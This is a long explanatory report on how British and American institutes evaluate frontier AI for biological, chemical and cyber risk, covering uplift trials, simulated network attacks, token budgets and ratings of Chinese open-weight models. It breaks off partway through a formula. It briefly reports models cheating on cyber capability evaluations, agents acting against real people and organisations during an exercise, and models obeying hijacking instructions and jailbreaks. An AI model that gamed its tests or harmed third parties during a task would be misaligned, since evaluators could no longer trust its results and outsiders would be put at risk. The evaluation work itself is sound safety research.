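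AISI's biology and chemistry question sets each contain more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. Experts, meaning people with doctorates or equivalent experience, averaged 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. The headline result, that models exceed experts by up to 60%, is relative to those scores, so a model 60% above the biology baseline gets about 61% of the marks. On the biology troubleshooting questions, which ask why an experiment failed, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or a little over 80% of the marks.

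The Virology Capabilities Test, by the non-profit SecureBio, produced a similar pattern. It has 322 troubleshooting questions, which its makers wanted to be impossible to answer by looking them up, according to the research group Epoch AI. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on portions of the test, and recent models scored 55% to 61%.

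These results are good evidence that models have specialised knowledge, especially where the questions are private. They are less reliable as a measure of risk because experts wrote the questions in terms that experts use. Someone without training may not know what to ask, or may fail to notice a wrong answer.

AISI uses language models to mark the open-ended answers, and says that checking their marking remains a major concern. RAND, an American research organisation, built an automated marker for dual-use biology answers, which could serve either legitimate research or misuse. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* that they needed a more rigorous study of the marker's accuracy before they could say whether it worked.

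Many questions have also become too easy. RAND researchers used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In a common version, a model with ability $\theta$ answers question $i$ correctly with probability

$$P_i(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}},$$

where $b_i$ is the question's difficulty and $a_i$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If every current model's ability is far above $b_i$, the question is saturated. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks had reached this point. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers thought relevant to real-world risks, but that relevance was a theoretical judgement and not something the scores could confirm.

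DualChem, a chemistry test, can still measure improvement because the best model scored only about 67%. Scale AI released it in October 2026, and the government chose the subject. The questions cover molecular design, synthesis and the handling of information, and they are deliberately written so that a chemist could ask them for good or bad reasons.

Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to learn how much a novice could gain from using a model. DualChem didn't test novices, so any benefit to a beginner has to be inferred. FedScoop's account also gives no score for human chemists, so it is hard to judge whether 67% is high. DualChem provides useful evidence about refusals. The researchers expected models to refuse more often on questions rated high in risk and low in benefit, but found no such relationship.

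### Written laboratory instructions

AISI asks models to write protocols, or step-by-step experimental instructions, for dual-use procedures and has language models mark them out of 10. Writing a protocol requires planning as well as knowledge, so it is closer to what an attacker would need than a list of facts. A score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing and the protocol would fail. The first models to pass this mark appeared in late 2024. AISI then had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory and found they were feasible.

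This laboratory check makes the scores much more credible, because it compares the judges' assessments with actual results. But AISI checked only selected protocols, and someone competent presumably carried them out, so a beginner might still fail with a protocol that worked in the laboratory. In a related test, models could find DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to assemble a complete design in the right order.

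AISI also found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9, assuming the usual convention). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the practical effect depends on the internet group's success rate. The Trends Report doesn't give either group's rate. If 1% of the internet group succeeded, the ratio would imply a success rate of about 4.5% with AI, while a 20% starting rate would imply about 54%.

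The comparison group matters just as much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, defines material uplift as the increase over what a person could achieve with other public resources, such as search engines and open literature.

Some developers now use a stronger comparison, testing a new model against an open one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes from an uplift trial and an outside assessment that the Beam model gave no advantage over a comparable open model. This may fairly describe what one more release adds. But if open models keep improving, every new model could pass such a test while the help available to an attacker keeps growing.

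Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. AISI uses it for help with harmful tasks, RAND for any gain in human performance, and OpenAI has used it for improvement between model versions, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).

### Novices at a computer

The largest measured benefits come from studies in which volunteers solve biology problems on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight sets of tasks and gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using several AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with or without AI.

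Overall, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline, but this comparison favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On six of the eight task sets, the novice results come from the same ten people, a small sample for conclusions about novices in general.

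Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, about half of what recent models score by themselves. The novices had somewhat older models, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but Zhang and colleagues also concluded that people weren't getting the best results their models could give. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how much a model helps an inexperienced user. If interfaces improve or people learn to rely on a model's answer, the gap could shrink even if the model didn't change.

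AISI has extended this approach to hacking. It commissioned a trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026, to learn how much AI helps less skilled attackers (RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Real hacking happens on a computer, whereas a biology study done on a computer stops before any physical work begins.

### Novices in a laboratory

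By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do practical work, as METR (2026), an independent evaluator, noted. To find out, the non-profit Active Site ran a trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

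The participants worked through five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants used benign materials in a fully equipped laboratory, and nobody taught them the techniques or told them which supplies to use. The AI companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, were off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance.

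That outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days earlier on average. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

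So few people finished that the main comparison could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI having cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

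The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is the better estimate, but they devised the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the result for growing cells reached conventional significance ($P = 0.025$) but fell well short of the 0.005 threshold that the *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommend for new causal claims. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reasonably concludes that AI probably did not have a large effect but may have had a modest one.

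Forecasters overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help them. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues reported forecasts that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it.

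The computer and laboratory studies differed in their participants, tasks and definitions of success, so their results alone don't show that AI helps with thinking but not with handling equipment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, does suggest that the benefit may be much greater for digital analysis. Completing the core laboratory sequence required three separate successes, whereas answering a question correctly required only one. More than half of each group could grow cells, but only about one participant in seventeen finished all three tasks.

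### Why the models did not help more

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing a task or watching others do it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus.

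SecureBio and RAND researchers reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models also frequently gave incorrect advice, including the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for assembling them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, compared these answers with those of 2026 models and found the newer ones more accurate. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's result is already out of date. Only another trial could show how much the better advice would help, because a novice still has to ask the right question and carry out the answer.

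The way participants used AI may also have limited its benefit. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask why cells look unhealthy. In AISI's internal studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at difficult laboratory work. Hong and colleagues found no such link for growing cells. Neither finding establishes whether heavier use helps, because participants chose how much to use the models, and a persistent person might both ask more questions and do better laboratory work.

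Some biologists think officials take too much comfort from novices' lack of experience. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, because 55% of the group without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But learning that one skill was not enough for most of them to complete the core tasks in eight weeks.

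### The distance from a volunteer to an attacker

Each kind of test removes one assumption and leaves others in place:

| Evidence | What it adds | What it still assumes about an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | The model has the relevant knowledge | They can ask the right questions and recognise a wrong answer |
| Protocols written by models | The model can organise its knowledge into a workable plan | They can follow the plan |
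| Computer tasks with novices | People without training can get useful answers | They can turn the answers into physical work |
| Laboratory trials with novices | People can, or cannot, do the physical work | They have the materials, equipment, time and intent |

The work in the Active Site trial was in some ways easier than a real attacker's would be. Participants had a laboratory and its contents supplied, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. An attacker would have to obtain materials and set up somewhere to work, probably in secret.

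In other ways, the trial made the work harder than it might be for a real attacker. Participants could not study outside their sessions or ask another person for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. A real attacker might work for years, recruit someone with experience or use a better model. Governments can also learn little from the trial about people who already have some training. These people need less help but can better judge a model's advice, so they may gain more from it. Hong and colleagues therefore warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

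Tests of general-purpose chatbots also leave out specialised biological software. In October 2026, AISI published a study of whether AI coding agents can recreate biological AI tools from the limited information in published papers. If they can, restricting access to the original tools offers less protection. A companion study of open-weight models that work with proteins found that removing hazardous data before training was effective, but further training could undo the protection.

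The published evidence is more limited for chemistry than for biology. AISI has question sets and protocol tasks, and DualChem adds harder questions, but none of these shows whether a novice could do the chemistry. The Beam developers ran an uplift trial for biology, but for chemical knowledge they relied on WMDP-Chem, a public set of 408 multiple-choice questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that this benchmark does not assess whether a model would give dangerous help in conversation.

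Better evidence also takes longer to gather. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, and by November researchers had reason to think that newer models would do better. Evaluators can run question sets within days of a model's arrival, so these will keep supplying most of the evidence before release. Occasional laboratory trials can show how well those scores reflect real risk, if someone repeats the trials as models improve. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain added funding for this area in autumn 2026, when it set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models AISI tests.

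## The British cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Cyber evaluators can build a simulated company network and let a model attack it. This brings their tests much closer to a real attack than biology evaluators can get, since those evaluators can't let anyone complete the act they worry about. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to take over one of its simulated networks from start to finish. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and given it to selected companies so that they could secure their own software. By the end of the month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete such a takeover.

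### Narrow tasks and cyber ranges

AISI uses two kinds of cyber test. One is a suite of capture-the-flag challenges, which it calls narrow tasks because each tests a few skills in isolation. AISI used 47 of these in late 2024 and had 95 by April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The challenges involve breaking weak encryption, attacking websites, working out what a program does without its source code, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The four difficulty levels are technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Recent models get five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels and 50 million on the two harder ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

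Real attackers have to combine many such skills, so AISI also tests models on simulated networks, or cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. A complete attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Models can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on either range.

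No model can process that much text at once. When the record of an attempt grows too long, the model summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. AISI told the models when they had completed a task but gave them no signals of partial progress (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*).

### The results of April and May 2026

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of its ten attempts. Across all ten it averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On the expert-level narrow tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It did not complete Cooling Tower. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that range, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

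AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and published its results in May, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Test | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 (2 of 10 in the first report) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, complete attacks | None | None | 3 of 10 |

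The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both ranges. AISI concluded that capability can jump between versions of the same model, without a new release. A government that tests only one checkpoint may therefore have out-of-date results before the public has heard of the model.

On the expert-level narrow tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. All four figures are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each. If that was the set-up, GPT-5.5 had three more successes than Mythos Preview out of 105 attempts each. AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview earlier in the month, and the difference between its two figures for that model is larger than GPT-5.5's lead. The scores do support AISI's broader conclusion, reported by Digital Watch, that the recent gains are not confined to one company's models.

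The easier levels hardly distinguish the leading models any more. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview scored roughly 95% on non-expert tasks, 85% on apprentice tasks and 93% on practitioner tasks, with the figures read from AISI's charts. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the same top group on the non-expert and apprentice tasks.

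### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model would succeed. If $\hat p$ is the observed success rate in $n$ independent attempts, a standard 95% interval for the true rate (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96 .$$

The interval runs from about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten, and from 31% to 83% for six in ten. These intervals overlap widely, and a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap of three or more successes could appear by chance about a quarter of the time. AISI would need about 40 attempts per checkpoint to distinguish reliably between true rates of 30% and 60%. GPT-5.5's change from two successes to three could easily be due to chance.

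Ten failed attempts also don't prove that a model can't complete an attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives every model except the newer Mythos checkpoint a score of 0 out of 10 on Cooling Tower. But a model that could complete the attack about 26% of the time would still have a 5% chance of failing all ten attempts.

The successes are more informative, provided the model didn't cheat. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. The exact success rate matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. For three successes in ten attempts, the bottom of the interval is 11%. Even at that rate, an attacker would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

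The average number of steps captures more information than a count of complete attacks, because a run that stops at step 30 scores higher than one that stops at step 5. But the steps must be done in order, so one difficult step can hide a model's ability on all the later ones, as happened on Cooling Tower. All these intervals describe further attempts on the same simulated network. They don't include the uncertainty about how a model would do on a different network, and two ranges are too few to estimate it.

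### From success rates to time horizons

AISI also uses the narrow tasks to estimate time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. It first gives each task a human completion time. For just over a third of the tasks, AISI timed experts doing the work, and for the rest it asked experts for an estimate. It then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In a common form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$ is

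$$P(\text{success}\mid t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha-\beta\log_2 t)}},$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the model's general ability and $\beta$ how quickly its success falls with each doubling of task length. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%:

$$h_{80}=2^{(\alpha-\ln 4)/\beta}.$$

AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. This means the model should succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The figure doesn't measure how long the model works, and it may not hold for other kinds of hacking. Human time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard.

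AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. Leaving out any single model changed that estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software engineering tests of METR, the independent evaluator, so the trend doesn't depend on one institute's choice of tasks. The horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend. In May, AISI could not say whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

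### Why the token budget matters

AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons, but up to 100 million on the ranges. It keeps the lower limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and because recent models succeed so often without the limit that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The institute accepts that the limit understates what current models can do.

The understatement used to be small. Most models stopped making progress early in an attempt, so extra tokens added cost and few successes. This changed with models released from about November 2025, as AISI and the security company Irregular found when they reran some of their private tests with much larger budgets. About 8% of AISI's tasks yielded a solution only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Success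 rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the budget $T$:

$$s(T)\approx s(T_0)+b\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{T}{T_0}\right).$$

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds a little over five percentage points. At that rate, gaining another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. A single attempt with the 50-million limit costs around $10 on average and always less than $60, so the expense comes from running many tasks several times.

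Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, tends to fall as the budget grows, and eventually rises again because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. An evaluator can use the lowest point to choose an economical budget, but an attacker who badly wants a particular result may be willing to spend far more.

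The cap also changes the apparent speed of progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, estimated the horizon at the frontier at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. A trend that doubles every 4.7 months would double about every 2.9 months if it were 60% steeper. The effect on the ranges is even larger. No model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so AISI would have recorded no successes under the cap it used for the narrow tasks.

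Larger token budgets don't always keep raising scores. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as having levelled off if its score was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this measure, all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The newer Mythos checkpoint had levelled off there with a high but imperfect score, so more tokens alone might not have turned its failures into successes. AISI, however, said in May that performance on the ranges would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

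### How long the suite lasted

The longest narrow task takes a human expert an estimated 12 hours. Starting from Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes, a model would need

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{720}{16}\right)\approx 5.5$$

doublings to reach it. At 4.7 months per doubling, that is about 26 months, which would have kept the suite useful until late 2027. At the eight-month rate that AISI estimated in November 2025, it would have lasted until 2029.

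The suite has only six tasks that take eight hours or more. About half a year after Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the cap.

Solving all six tasks doesn't establish that Mythos Preview had a 12-hour horizon, because the sample is small. A model that solves about 61% of tasks of this length would have a 5% chance of solving all six. The tasks may also be easier for models than their human times suggest. AISI has since found that an hour-long task typically takes an agent millions of tokens and that an eight-hour task should take roughly four to eight times as many, but Mythos Preview finished these tasks within 2.5 million. AISI also had only a few human timings for the six tasks and could easily have sampled harder ones.

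The horizon estimates from mid-2026 have the same problem. They assume that difficulty rises steadily with human time, which doesn't fit a model that fails some short tasks and completes all the long ones. The fitted curve takes account of every task, and Mythos Preview failed about 15% of its apprentice-level attempts with 2.5 million tokens. This helps explain why AISI put the frontier at two hours at the lower budget, which seems low for a model that solves every eight-hour task.

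A suite of this kind stops giving precise estimates before models solve every task in it. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, evaluators need enough tasks beyond that length that the model sometimes fails. If the model succeeds at nearly all the longest tasks, a curve that turns down at 15 hours may fit the data almost as well as one that turns down at 100. This explains why AISI's error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 extend so far upwards. The 14-hour estimate at the higher budget is also an extrapolation, since the suite has no 14-hour task. Longer tasks would help, but an expert would need more than a working day to complete each one for the human timing.

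### Networks without defenders

The ranges are not saturated in the same way, but AISI warned in April that they are easier targets than many real networks. Nobody watches the network or responds to an intrusion, and the usual defensive tools are missing. The agent also starts with network access, which a real attacker would first have to gain, for instance with a stolen password. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems where the attacker already has access, and said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended ones.

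The range also doesn't penalize an agent for setting off alarms. The agent can scan every machine and try one attack after another, which might get it shut out of a monitored network within minutes. The score therefore doesn't measure stealth, and a noisy attack isn't evidence that the model can't work quietly, because it had no reason to.

Tests by Irregular suggest that this omission matters. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that later OpenAI model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On evading detection, the models scored 52% and 51%. If other models follow the same pattern, scores from undefended ranges will exaggerate progress against organisations that monitor their networks closely.

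An undefended range may be fairly realistic for the many organisations that lack active defences. The results also concern models acting alone, but a skilled person could steer a model past the obstacles that stop it. AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards separately.

### Other evidence on Mythos Preview

AISI's caution was about defended networks. Some sceptics went further and doubted that Mythos Preview was much of an advance, noting that GPT-5.5 matched it on several benchmarks and had caused no catastrophe. When Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026, it treated finding a software flaw and exploiting a known one as separate abilities.

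To assess exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5). Epoch AI suggests that the two models had looked so similar because some evaluators had tested an early Mythos checkpoint that was close to GPT-5.5, and because several of the benchmarks used to compare them were nearly saturated. It identifies AISI's newer checkpoint with the version that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. If that is right, AISI's first published results came from a weaker model than the one already in use.

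The index includes both AISI's narrow tasks and its ranges, so it is not an independent check on the institute. Epoch AI lists the ranges among the tests that contributed most to Mythos Preview's lead, but it also lists ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which use known vulnerabilities in real software such as the Linux kernel and the JavaScript engine V8. A model that can exploit these vulnerabilities can do more than solve puzzles written for a test.

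The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for its partners to search their software, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited open-source library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

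Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, but its advantage in finding flaws may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This conclusion rebuts the claim that the results were hype, but it doesn't settle AISI's question, because almost all the evidence comes from software that nobody was defending at the time.

### The harder ranges

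AISI predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models. It has since built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. One exercise compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI later disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations during the exercise.

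Zero Energy is the hardest range so far, and AISI published results for it on 1 December 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the range took five months to build and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on each machine. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker to find. The model has to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the research systems.

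Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even with so few attempts, these results are much clearer than the spring results, because the 95% intervals start at about 76% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 74% for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges.

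A misconfigured router made the task easier than AISI intended. It let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, although they still had no login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits. No security team responded to the intrusion, AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which AISI considers unusual today.

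"Hardened" can also mean different things. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed attempt on Zero Energy, but in Irregular's tests it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that AISI's result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thought it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Many of those networks may be less secure than the simulation, even with the gaps in its defences.

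Success rates on Zero Energy no longer distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost still do. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, 40 attempts would cost less than $7,000, so cost alone need not limit samples to ten. In the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and start some attempts from outside the network, which will also test whether a model can get in.

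## The American ratings of Chinese open-weight models

CAISI published five evaluations of Chinese AI models between September 2025 and July 2026. All the models are open-weight, so nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to do this work. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre's assignment also covers the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and any security weaknesses or foreign influence that adversaries' models might bring.

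| Models and date of report | Finding on capability | What else CAISI measured |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | Cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political content, adoption |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | A modest improvement on V3.1 | Political content in four languages, downloads |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About 8 months behind the frontier | Cost |
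| Z.ai's GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Hijacking, refusals on hacking and biology |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, July 2026 (with AISI) | Well below the leading American models at hacking | Whether its safeguards blocked the tests |

### Cost, security and political content

The first report compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. V3.1, the best of the three, trailed most in software engineering and hacking. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) noted that GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, matched V3.1's performance at a 35% lower cost on average. But by May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model CAISI thought comparable in ability and price. It ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, counting only tasks that both models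 solved.

CAISI's security tests produced larger differences. In tests of agent hijacking, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, was 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to obey malicious instructions hidden in material it read. With a common jailbreak, it answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

To measure political content, CAISI asked sensitive questions and checked the answers against Chinese Communist Party talking points. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. A test in English alone would have missed most of the effect. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, claims that CAISI has found closer alignment with the talking points in every new Chinese model. K2 Thinking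 doesn't fit that claim, because it was only about as censored in Chinese as the older R1-0528.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has the most detailed safeguard tests. CAISI put the model in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and tried the best of 31 public hijacking attacks, but none succeeded. Against attacks that an automated system had tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American models. This comparison used only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

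GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when they were combined with public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to write working exploits without saying why. An evaluator who tested only the malicious requests would have concluded that the model had fairly strong safeguards against misuse for hacking.

CAISI tested the American models' capabilities with the companies' system-level safeguards, such as filters outside the model, switched off. For the security and safeguard tests, it had them on, but ran the Chinese models without added filters, as someone who downloads them would. Each setup suits its purpose, but GPT-5.5's strong hacking results came from a different setup than its refusals, and the refusal results compare a whole American product with a Chinese model on its own. CAISI also warns that users can remove an open model's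 refusals altogether, so the refusal tests measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

### Turning answers into ratings

CAISI combines results from many benchmarks into a single rating with item response theory, the method RAND researchers used to find biology questions that had become too easy. In CAISI's version, the chance that model $i$ solves task $j$ depends only on the gap between the model's ability $\theta_i$ and the task's difficulty $\delta_j$:

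$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}} .$$

This form treats every task as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. CAISI says it chose this form because it is simple and predicts results well. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because the tasks they share link their results.

CAISI then converts ability into points, on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. If $R_i$ is a model's rating and $D_j$ a task's difficulty in points,

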